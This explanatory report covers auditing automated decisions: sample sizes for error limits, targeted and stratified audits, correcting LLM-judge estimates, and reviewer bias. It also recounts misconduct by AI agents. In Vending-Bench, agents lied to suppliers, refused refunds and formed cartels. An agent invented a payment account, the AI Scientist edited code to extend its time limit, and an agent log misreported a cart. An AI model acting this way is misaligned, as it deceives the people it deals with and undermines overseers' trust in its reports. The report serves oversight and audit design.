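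Similarly, suppose the system reduces its error rate by also blocking the 1,000 payments it rates as riskiest out of 20,000, and 210 of those were wrong. Auditors would then find about 190 errors among the remaining 19,000 payments, or 1% instead of 2%. They would not see the 790 legitimate invoices that the company had stopped paying.

An optimiser can't be given an equivalent of the fixed wage that Holmström and Milgrom recommend for people, because without a score it has no basis for choosing one route over another. The company can add the neglected results to the score or set limits, such as a maximum delay for any parcel. It should also keep some measures out of the score and have people check them. A program that follows fixed rules won't change its own behaviour to raise a score, but the engineers who tune it may adjust its rules to do so.

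AI agents are harder to predict. They receive their goals in words, and their training also gives them habits, such as being helpful, that may conflict with those goals. Managers have to test whether an agent told to make a profit will treat people badly to do so.

### AI agents in a simulated shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has them run simulated and real shops. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and a vending machine, and has one simulated year to make money. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

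The simulation also has to represent physical work. The original version, *Vending-Bench* (2025), used a second AI agent to simulate the people or robots who would stock the machine and collect the cash.

In September 2026 Andon Labs published results for three new models, each of which ran the business six times. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares their average final balances with those of earlier models and describes how the agents behaved. Some of the behavior in the table comes from a competitive version, in which several agents run machines at the same location.

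| Model | Average final balance when running alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
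| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

The balances don't show how the models behaved. GPT-6 Sol lied and earned almost as much as GPT-6 Astra, which did not lie, so dishonesty was not necessary for a high score. Opus 5.5 also lied, but it earned the least of the five models. A single measure of misconduct would also have missed a good deal. For example, Opus 5.5 would have passed a test for price-fixing despite its lies.

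Some of the lies did raise profits. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each can of soda. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested but failed to get, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. Both would look like skilful purchasing in the accounts.

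Andon Labs found the lies by comparing the agents' emails with their execution records. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model when it wrote the message, or if the model's written reasoning showed that it had invented the number. This sensibly excludes honest mistakes, but it could miss a lie about something other than a figure in the record if the reasoning did not reveal the intent.

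The ranking is less certain than the examples. Andon Labs reports a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, so Opus 5's lead of just under $2,000 over Opus 5.5 may be due to chance. The scores that the research organisation Epoch AI publishes in *Vending-Bench 2* come from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they are not an independent check.

A simulation also doesn't show how the same agents would treat real people. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* makes this point about a run in which Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A model might behave differently with real customers, particularly if its instructions don't make the bank balance the only goal. Still, companies give software narrow targets, so the test is relevant to them.

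### AI agents in real shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model, Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was small, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The agent's main fault was that it was too generous.

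The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent sold metal cubes at a loss, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to send payments to an account it had made up. It also ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sell online for $15. The falling balance showed that something was wrong, but staff had to read the agent's messages to find out what.

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the partners switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools. They also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up the whole price of an item, so a manager who tracked only discounts would have overstated the improvement.

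Weeks with a loss became rare in the second phase, but the possible causes cannot be separated without a comparison shop. The agent now had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and it could always see what it had paid for its stock. The customers, who were Anthropic's own employees, had also started to tire of haggling. Anthropic suspects that the business may have made money despite its chief executive.

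The profit figures also left out some legal risks. Both agents were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage. Neither plan went ahead, so the accounts were unaffected.

Anthropic attributes many of the real shop's problems to the models' training to be helpful, which led them to act more like a friend than a merchant. The simulated agents of 2026 were often ruthless instead. They ran on models about a year newer and had different customers, so the contrast doesn't show that simulation made them ruthless. The real shop's customers were Anthropic employees who were trying to trick the AI shopkeeper. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal also tried to trick an AI-run kiosk there. Futurism's *AIs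 Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the kiosk started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Later real businesses have also struggled. In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). By September the shop was short of customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a report by SFGate. But the rent is $90,000 a year, and Observer reports that the founders are not aiming for retail margins, so judging the agent's management would require a comparison with a similar shop run by a human.

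In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Early results cover 15 of these businesses. Together they had made 12 sales, and each had lost between $18 and $503. The business with the smallest loss had made no sales. At this stage, ranking by profit mostly favours the agents that have spent the least.

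## Choosing which cases to check, and how many

An organisation can usually check only some of its cases. Whether the payments company's 400 checks a month are enough depends on the error limit and on how sure the managers want to be that the system stays within it.

### How many error-free checks support a limit

Suppose exactly 2% of the month's payments are wrong. A payment drawn at random then has a 98% chance of being right, two have a 0.98 × 0.98 chance of both being right, and *n* payments have a 0.98ⁿ chance of all being right. At 149 payments, this chance falls just below 5%. So if the error rate were 2% or higher, staff who checked 149 random payments would find nothing wrong in fewer than one audit in 20. Statisticians say that an audit that finds no errors in 149 payments supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that the error rate is below 2%.

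The same reasoning works for any error limit *p* and any accepted chance δ of being fooled by luck. The number of error-free checks must satisfy (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives:

*n* = ln δ / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

| Error limit | Error-free checks needed at 95% confidence | Hours of work at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 15 |
| 2% | 149 | 37 |
| 1% | 299 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7,489 |

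At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer. The standards organisation ASTM publishes a practice for samples that show no defects. Inspectors can use it to find either the sample size needed for a limit or the limit that a sample supports. If the company's 400 checks found no errors, they would support a limit of about 0.75%.

The 95% describes the method, not any particular system. A manager who audits many systems with error rates of 2% or more will wrongly pass at most 5% of them. This doesn't mean that 95% of the systems that pass are within the limit. If nearly every system the company tries is bad, most of those that pass may have passed by luck.

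The calculation also depends on drawing each payment at random from the whole month. If staff do that, it doesn't matter whether the errors are bunched together. Even if all 400 wrong payments went to one supplier, each draw would still have a 2% chance of hitting one. But if staff save time by checking 149 payments from a single afternoon, those payments may all come from the same situation.

Random checks are nearly useless against very rare disasters. If the company could tolerate a ruinous payment only once in a million, it would need about 3 million error-free checks, or every payment it makes in twelve and a half years. If one of the month's 20,000 payments sends $2 million to a fraudster, 400 random checks have a 2% chance of including it. Staff would have to check 19,000 payments to have a 95% chance.

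The same problem arises with a fault that occasionally spoils a whole month's payments. The sample then consists of months, so the company would need 149 clean ones to show that the fault occurs in fewer than 2% of months. By then it would have changed the system many times, and the older months would provide little evidence about the current version. Spending caps, restricted permissions and prior approval of the largest payments protect better against such faults.

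### Passing a system that makes some errors

A rule that allows no errors will fail many good systems. One with a true error rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 checks without an error. The company can allow a few errors if it checks more payments. It should choose the largest number *c* for which a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of showing *c* errors or fewer. With *n* checks, that chance is the sum, for *k* from 0 to *c*, of:

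C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* payments out of *n*. If the error rate is exactly at the limit of 2%, the chance of finding three errors or fewer in 400 checks is 4.1%, and the chance of finding four or fewer is 9.7%. So the audit supports the limit at 95% confidence only if it finds three errors or fewer. The upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate the audit has not ruled out, is about 1.9% after three errors and 2.3% after four.

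The staff in the example found eight errors, so the system fails. But eight errors do not show that its error rate is over the limit either. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.9% to 3.9%, or roughly 170 to 780 wrong payments in the month. Staff would need to find 14 errors to show at 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 2%.

Any count from 4 to 13 errors is too weak to show whether the system is within the limit or over it, so managers should decide beforehand what to do in that range. They can require evidence that the system is within the limit, in which case it fails at 4 errors, or they can wait for evidence that it is over the limit, in which case it keeps running until the count reaches 14. The first rule seems right for a new system that pays out money.

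### The two wrong verdicts

In its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, the US regulator for company auditors (PCAOB) distinguishes two ways a sample can mislead. *Incorrect acceptance* means passing accounts that contain a serious misstatement, and *incorrect rejection* means failing accounts that don't contain one. PCAOB considers incorrect rejection mainly a waste of effort, because the auditor will normally do more work and reach the right conclusion. Incorrect acceptance is worse, because the auditor has no reason to look further.

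Incorrectly rejecting an automated operation can be more expensive than this suggests, because the company may go back to paying invoices by hand or spend weeks looking for a fault that isn't there. With 400 checks, it will also happen often. A system with a true error rate of 1%, half the permitted rate, passes only about 43% of the time. At 0.5%, it passes about 86% of the time, so it still fails in one or two months of a typical year.

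A larger sample reduces this problem without raising the chance of passing a system that should fail. In each row below, the chance of passing a system at the 2% limit is 5% or less.

| Random checks | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% | 47% | 37 |
| 400 | 3 | 43% | 86% | 100 |
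| 1,000 | 12 | 79% | over 99% | 250 |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% | over 99% | 500 |

If managers expect an error rate of about 0.5%, 400 checks may be enough to show that the rate is below a limit of 2%. If they expect 1%, they should either check at least 1,000 cases or ask whether they need a limit as low as 2%. Checking more cases doesn't correct for errors that reviewers miss.

The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, publishes with the federal inspectors general, contains a table of this kind for a 5% limit and 90% confidence. An auditor may check 45 items and allow no deviations from the required procedure, or check 78 and allow one, 105 and allow two, 132 and allow three, or 158 and allow four. GAO generally accepts 90% because its auditors also learn about the same controls from other tests, so that reason doesn't apply to a company whose only evidence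 is its monthly sample.

Before starting, the auditor has to choose a row of GAO's table, which sets the sample size and the number of deviations allowed. GAO tells auditors who find too many deviations not to enlarge the sample and judge it by the same table, because each extra attempt gives the control another chance to pass by luck. If the true deviation rate were exactly 5%, the control would pass about 10% of the time under any single row, but about 22% of the time if the auditor started with 45 items and moved down a row after each failure.

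Some methods allow auditors to look at the results as they go. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents one for estimating what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated. It is equivalent to having an imaginary gambler bet against each possible value of that fraction. Bets against the true value are fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 on them. The auditor rules out every value against which the gambler has won that much, and can stop as soon as the remaining range is narrow enough. The chance of ruling out the true value is at most 5% over the whole sequence of checks, so stopping early or continuing does not invalidate the result.

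### Four ways to pick cases

| Design | How staff pick payments | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Every payment has the same chance | The overall error rate, with a margin of error | Whether very rare errors exist, or precise rates for small groups |
| Stratified sample | At random within groups such as new and old suppliers | A rate for each group and, after weighting, for the whole | Precise rates for groups with few checks |
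| Sample in proportion to money | Every dollar has the same chance | How much money the system overpaid | How much it underpaid, or how many small errors it made |
| Targeted audit | The payments that look riskiest | That particular payments were wrong | The error rate, or that unchecked payments were right |

None of these designs can find errors outside the list that staff sample from. PCAOB points out that sampling recorded items will not reveal items that nobody recorded. For the same reason, the company has to sample its blocked payments separately. Staff also must not quietly replace a sampled payment because its paperwork is missing, since missing paperwork may be a sign of the errors they are looking for. GAO has auditors count an item as an error if they cannot examine it in some other way, unless doing so would not change the conclusion.

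#### Stratified samples

Suppose 2,000 of the month's payments go to new suppliers and 18,000 to established ones. A random audit of 400 would include only about 40 payments to new suppliers. Staff instead draw 200 from each group and find 12 errors among the new suppliers (6%) and 2 among the established ones (1%). Those rates imply 120 and 180 wrong payments, or 300 in all, 1.5% of the month's total. Dividing 14 errors by 400 checks would give 3.5%, which is too high because new suppliers make up half the sample but only a tenth of the payments.

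Splitting the sample equally gives a much better estimate for new suppliers than an ordinary random sample of 400 would, but a slightly less precise overall estimate. If the company cared only about the overall rate, it would get a more precise estimate from about 84 checks on new suppliers and 316 on established ones. GAO suggests considering separate samples when an organisation's locations can change their own controls, because one depot's results may then be weak evidence about another's.

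#### Sampling in proportion to money

Auditors who care more about the dollar amount of errors than their number can give every dollar the same chance of selection. If a month's payments total $40 million and staff make 400 selections, they select one dollar in every $100,000 and check the payment it belongs to. They will check every payment of $100,000 or more. A $2,000 payment has a 2% chance of being checked, and a $50 payment has a 0.05% chance.

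To estimate the total overpayment, auditors treat each error as a proportion of the item's amount. GAO gives an example with one selection for every $300,000. A $1,000 item is overstated by $100, or 10%, so the auditor projects a $30,000 error (10% of $300,000). A $500,000 item is overstated by $50,000, and the auditor adds that amount without scaling it up, because every item of that size is checked. The total projected error is $80,000.

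This method works best for overpayments when errors are uncommon. An invoice for $10,000 that the system paid as $10 has almost no chance of being selected, even though the supplier is still owed $9,990. GAO uses the method when it expects errors in no more than 10% of the sampled items.

An AI system's predictions can make such samples more efficient. Shekhar and colleagues let the auditor favour payments that are both large and, according to the AI, probably misstated. A second version of their method, for when the AI's accuracy is unknown, gives its predictions less weight if they don't match what the auditor finds. With either version, wrong predictions mean the auditor has to check more payments, but the confidence statement remains valid because it rests on each payment's known chance of being selected.

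### Running random and targeted audits together

Suppose staff check the 200 payments with the highest risk scores in a month and find that 30 of them are wrong. That is 15%, but the company can't conclude that 15% of its 20,000 payments, or 3,000, are wrong, because staff checked only the ones that looked most suspicious. Finding no errors in a targeted audit wouldn't show that the other payments are correct, either. If the score is designed to detect duplicates but the system's real fault is misreading prices, staff could check hundreds of suspicious payments without finding one error. GAO says it is incorrect to project results from a targeted audit onto items that nobody tested.

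A targeted audit is still worth doing because it finds errors quickly. Here staff found 30 errors in 50 hours, or one every 100 minutes. At an error rate of 1.5%, a random audit takes almost 17 hours per error.

The company can combine the two by checking all 200 suspicious payments and a random sample of the other 19,800. If staff find 6 errors in a sample of 400, or 1.5%, they can estimate that the 19,800 contain 297 errors. Adding the 30 known errors, which are an exact count, gives an estimated total of 327, or about 1.6% of the month's payments.

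The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 tax returns a year in a stratified random sample to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and picks others by risk to collect the money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They used the results of the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as their population of taxpayers, and used different methods to choose 600 returns a year from it.

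Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, but model estimates of the average underpayment among all taxpayers based on those audits were off by 16.4% on average. Purely random selection reduced the average error to 1.5% but recovered only $12.7 million. It also led to more audits of people who owed little or nothing, with 53% of random audits resulting in an adjustment of less than $200, compared with about 37% of targeted ones.

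Henderson and colleagues proposed a compromise in which risky returns have a higher chance of selection but every return has some chance. The auditor weights each result by the inverse of that chance. If payments were audited this way, an error found in a payment with a 1-in-2 chance of selection would count as 2 errors, and one found in a payment with a 1-in-50 chance would count as 50. Their best version recovered $41.5 million, an amount statistically indistinguishable from the targeted method's, with an average error of 0.4%.

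The 0.4% is an average over repeated trials in which high and low estimates largely cancelled out. Individual estimates varied about twice as much as those from a purely random sample. An organisation gets only one estimate a year, so two separate audits may be better for a small company. They are also easier to explain to managers.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting to adjust the amount of auditing as results come in. Each decision has a confidence score. An auditor checks every decision that scores below a threshold, and spot-checks the rest with a small fixed probability. The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape checking near a target, such as 20%. The auditor corrects decisions before they become final, so this is prior approval for selected cases, but the same rule could be used to choose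 which payments to audit afterwards.

If the spot-check probability is 5%, an error found in a spot check stands for 20 errors, 19 of which probably escaped, so the threshold rises sharply and the auditor checks more cases. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. With a 20% target, one spot-checked error raises the threshold as much as 75 errors found below it lower it. The method requires no assumption about how good the confidence scores are, and poor scores only increase the number of checks.

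The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, because its margin widens as the number of errors falls. At typical settings for the 5% example, the margin could be 40 divided by the number of errors. With 400 errors, the share of errors that go uncaught could differ from the target by 10 percentage points, and with 40 errors there would be no guarantee. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant that limits uncaught errors as a share of all decisions rather than of all errors. Its margin over 20,000 payments would be 0.2 percentage points, and it better fits an error limit such as 2%. Both versions assume that the auditor is always right.

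### Using an AI judge on every case

The company could also have a second AI model, called an LLM (large language model) judge, read every invoice and flag payments that look wrong. These flags can guide a targeted audit, but the share of payments flagged is not the error rate, because the judge will miss some errors and flag some correct payments.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepted or rejected answers after seeing a few examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one set of questions and 15.6 on another. An equal skew towards rejections had no such effect. A payments company could easily make this mistake, because nearly all of the few examples it took from its files would be correct payments. Balancing the examples removed the inflation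 in the experiment, but the judge still got individual cases wrong.

The company can correct the judge's estimate by having people check a random sample. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the formula, which in words is:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all cases − (judge's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample)

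Suppose the judge flags 600 of the month's 20,000 payments, or 3%. In a random sample of 400, it flags 10, or 2.5%, while people find that 4 of the 400 are wrong, or 1%. The judge overstates the rate in the sample by 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from 3% gives a corrected estimate of 1.5%, or 300 wrong payments.

This is higher than the 1% that people found in the sample because flagged payments were less common in the sample than in the whole month. That suggests the sample happened to contain fewer errors too.

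The correction is right on average however bad the judge is, but it doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Suppose all 4 wrong payments were among the 10 that the judge flagged, so that people and the judge disagreed on 6. The corrected estimate would then have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 using only the human checks, so the company would have been better off without the judge.

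A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by making only part of the adjustment. It starts from the 1% rate from the human checks and adds a fraction of the half-point difference between the judge's two rates, so the estimate falls between 1% and the original 1.5%. In this example the best fraction is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 1.2% with a margin of about 0.8 points. These margins are only approximate because there are so few errors. The improvement is modest, and the company still needs all 400 human checks to get it.

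An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, uses the share of real errors the judge catches and the share of correct payments it does not flag. Chen and colleagues prove that this correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. It would be especially unreliable here, because the company would have to estimate the share of errors caught from only four errors.

People must check a random sample from the same set of payments. If they check only what the judge flags, they will find its false alarms but never the errors it misses. The sample also has to be large enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software tool that requires at least 15 human-checked cases, partly because earlier research found that the correction can do worse than human checks alone when there are very few. Fifteen is far too few for payments,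 because at an error rate of 1%, a sample of that size has an 86% chance of containing no errors.

### Auditing whether researchers understand their own work

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply the sample-size formula to AI companies' research. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code, and worry that the staff responsible no longer understand it. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the staff responsible for it, who must answer without AI help. If the staff can't explain an important part, any release that depends on the work would stop until they can.

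Such audits take far longer than checking an invoice, so the number matters. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many it takes to meet at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of meeting a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The 45 in the first row is also GAO's smallest sample, because both come from the same formula with a rate of 5% and a confidence level of 90%. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, which would trigger closer scrutiny. That is a modest number for a large laboratory to carry out every three months. But if all 17 passed, the laboratory could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 16% of the work would fail, which is not enough to show that nearly everybody understands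 their work.

The calculation assumes that auditors choose work at random and that one failure in the sample makes another no more likely. The second assumption does not hold if auditors save time by examining several pieces of work from the same team. Suppose a quarter of teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it. If the 17 audits cover only four randomly chosen teams, the chance of finding a failure is 68%, not 99%. Auditors could avoid this by drawing each piece of work separately from a full list, but they might then have to learn about 17 different projects.

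Later audits may also differ from earlier ones because staff tell each other what the auditors asked. The audits have done some good if staff respond by learning their work properly, but if they only rehearse answers, the failure rate falls without any gain in understanding.

Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose much of the work they check by its importance or by warning signs, such as a lack of human review. Auditors would pick some at random or by stratified sampling to follow trends. They could also drop a planned audit after a first look at the evidence, but not one they picked at random. That exception is essential because dropping the cases that look fine would turn the random sample into a targeted one.

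## Judging whether a checked decision was right

A sample gives a useful error rate only if reviewers judge each case correctly. A reviewer who reads the system's reasons for a payment and finds them sensible will probably mark the payment correct, whether or not the company owed the money. A safer method is for the reviewer to work out the answer before seeing the system's.

### Reviewing one case

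1. Collect evidence that the system did not produce, such as the bank's record, the depot's delivery scan and the supplier's signed contract.
2. Decide from that evidence what the system should have done, and write the answer down before seeing what it did.
3. Compare the two answers.
4. If they differ, record the kind of error, its size, and whether the system could have avoided it.
5. Have a second person repeat a share of the cases without seeing the first person's verdicts.

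Reviewers have to get their evidence from the original source. If the system misread an invoice for $1,400 as $4,100, the accounts database will show a debt of $4,100, and a reviewer who compares the payment only with the database will miss the error.

Hiding the system's answer takes some preparation, because the bank statement that lists earlier payments also lists the one under review. A colleague can remove that line and separate the documents that existed when the system paid from those that arrived later.

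Suppose the payments company's system paid a packaging supplier on 12 March for an order of 400 boxes. The reviewer starts with the earlier documents. The contract sets the price at $11.50 per box, or $10 per box for orders of 300 or more. The delivery scan shows that 400 boxes arrived on 9 March, and the bank statement shows that the company had already paid a $500 deposit. The reviewer writes down that the company owed $4,000 less $500, or $3,500.

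The reviewer then opens the later documents, which show that the depot recounted the boxes on 14 March and found only 380. This reduces the debt by another $200, to $3,300. The reviewer learns only at this point that the system paid $4,600.

| Reason for the overpayment | Evidence | Available on 12 March? | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| System paid the full price | Supplier's contract | Yes | $600 |
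| System ignored the deposit | Bank record | Yes | $500 |
| 20 boxes were missing | Depot's recount | No | $200 |

The company should ask for $1,300 back, but only $1,100 of that points to a fault in the system. If the missing boxes had been the only problem, the payment would still count towards the error rate, because the company did not owe the full sum. But a careful clerk would have paid the same amount, so the remedy would be to count more accurately at the depot. It is therefore worth keeping one tally of payments that turned out wrong and another of payments that were wrong on the evidence available when the system made them.

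After reaching a verdict, the reviewer can open the execution record to look for the cause. The record might show that the system read the price on the contract's first page and never opened the page of discounts. In that case, the system may also have overpaid other suppliers that offer volume discounts.

Some decisions can't be judged right or wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people whether an AI agent's answers were correct and let them reply that they had too little information. During the study, the researchers realised that this reply was valid for several answers. An audit form should offer the same option so that reviewers don't have to guess, but unresolved payments shouldn't count as correct.

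### Having a second person repeat some cases

A second reading shows whether two people applying the same rules reach the same verdict. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this check in *Beyond Accuracy* when sorting 934 explanations that AI reviewers had given for rejecting correct work. Two AI judges labelled all of them, and two people labelled 103 without seeing the AI judges' labels. The researchers discarded a third set of labels because it was nearly identical to another and so probably not independent.

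They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two people's labels had a kappa of 0.87.

Adjusting for chance agreement matters for payments because nearly all of them are right. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 40 payments and mark 2 as wrong, but only one payment is on both lists. They agree on 38 of the 40, or 95%, but disagree on two of the three payments that either marked as wrong. Since each passes 95% of payments, they would agree on about 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.47.

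With so few errors, a random sample of cases would include few that the two reviewers might disagree about. The company could instead give the second reviewer all 8 payments that the first marked wrong. These should be mixed with 40 that passed, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague found an error will look for one. At 15 minutes each, the 48 checks would take 12 hours.

Chen and colleagues only wanted to measure disagreements, so they did not need to resolve them. A company needs a third person to settle disagreements because it has to decide whether to ask for its money back. Frequent disagreements may mean that the rules are unclear, for example about whether a discount applies to the boxes ordered or the boxes delivered.

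### Bad decisions and bad luck

An auditor who looks only at results can misjudge a decision. For example, a routing system sends a van along a motorway, and ten minutes later a crash closes the road, so thirty parcels arrive late. The system sends another van over a bridge that the city had announced it would close, but the work starts late and the van crosses in time. Judging by the deliveries alone, the auditor would fault the first route and pass the second.

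People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its result. In the first experiment in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they were told the operation succeeded, and −0.05 when they were told the man died.

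The students might have suspected the physician of knowing something they did not, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more than anyone else. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Forty people rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. On average, they gave the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the decision to take the $200 more highly when they learned that the gamble would have lost.

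Telling reviewers to ignore the result is unlikely to stop it from influencing their judgment. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should affect their ratings. Seven said no, but those seven still rated decisions higher when the results were good. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had been influenced by them.

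The original samples were small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case online with 692 people and found a larger effect. Ratings of the decision differed between success and failure by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original. This may be because each person saw only one version of the case, while many of the original students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. The effect also appeared among people who said results should not count.

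None of these people were trained auditors, so the size of the effect in an audit is uncertain. It is probably smaller for payments, which a reviewer can check largely by arithmetic, than for routes and rosters, where a reviewer has to judge whether a risk was reasonable.

Results are still useful evidence sometimes. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, if the reviewer doesn't have that information directly. Reviewers can also use results to correct an estimate when there are many similar decisions. Suppose a routing system estimates a 10% chance of delay for each of 200 trips on different days, and 50 run late instead of the expected 20. The estimate was wrong, even though each route may have looked reasonable based on it.

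For a single case, the auditor should judge the decision by the information available to the system at the time, including anything it could have looked up but didn't. If a van is delayed by a motorway crash that happened after it left, the delay is bad luck. If the system sends the van over a bridge after the city has published its closure, the decision is bad even if the van gets across.

### When to check the method as well

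In Passi and Singh's laboratory case, the agent passed its test by luck. It had picked a single fly with an unusually large amount of labelled data and in effect copied that fly's measurements to represent the whole group. The same method could have given a badly wrong answer with a different group of flies.

A payment can be right by luck, as when a system copies last month's amount and the amount due has not changed. This does no harm if the payment is a one-off. It matters if the system will use the same method again on cases that may differ, or if the true result will take months to appear. It also matters if the audit allows a wide margin, because more bad methods will then produce acceptable answers.

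Sometimes the organisation has to get the method right as well as the result. A roster may cover every shift and still be unacceptable if the system chose people by a characteristic that the law forbids it to use. Passi and Singh also cite the AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A check of the finished experiment would not show this attempt to get round a restriction.

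Checking a method doesn't always require reading the whole execution record. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The laboratory's lead researcher had a quick test, which was to plot the positions of the left and right legs, since these should move alternately when a fly walks. If the plotted positions didn't alternate, something had gone wrong before the labelling began.

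Such a test can miss smaller faults. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs and the plot still looks plausible, but the labels no longer match the fly's movements. A similar fault in accounts could shift a column of amounts down one row, so that each supplier receives the amount owed to the previous one.

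Staff may learn more about how the system decides payments from a few tests with changed inputs than from hours of reading logs. For example, they can copy an old invoice into a test version of the system, raise the price by 10%, and see whether the proposed payment changes. If it stays the same, the system isn't using the price on the invoice.

The system's method can be valid even if a person would have used a different one. The researcher used a simple speed threshold to separate the two leg positions, but accepted that a trained classifier could also be valid. The reviewer needs to judge whether the method would work on the cases the system is likely to handle.

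The fly case comes from fieldwork in one laboratory that was testing agents, so it doesn't show how often agents get right answers by bad methods. A company could estimate how often this happens in its own system by checking the method used in a random sample of correct payments.

### What execution records are worth as evidence

An execution record usually contains both entries from other software, such as a bank's confirmation that it sent $4,600, and the AI system's own descriptions of what it did. A reviewer can generally rely on the bank's confirmation, but the AI system's descriptions may be wrong.

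Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this happen in the first of three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps. One participant asked the agent to order a pizza, then also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

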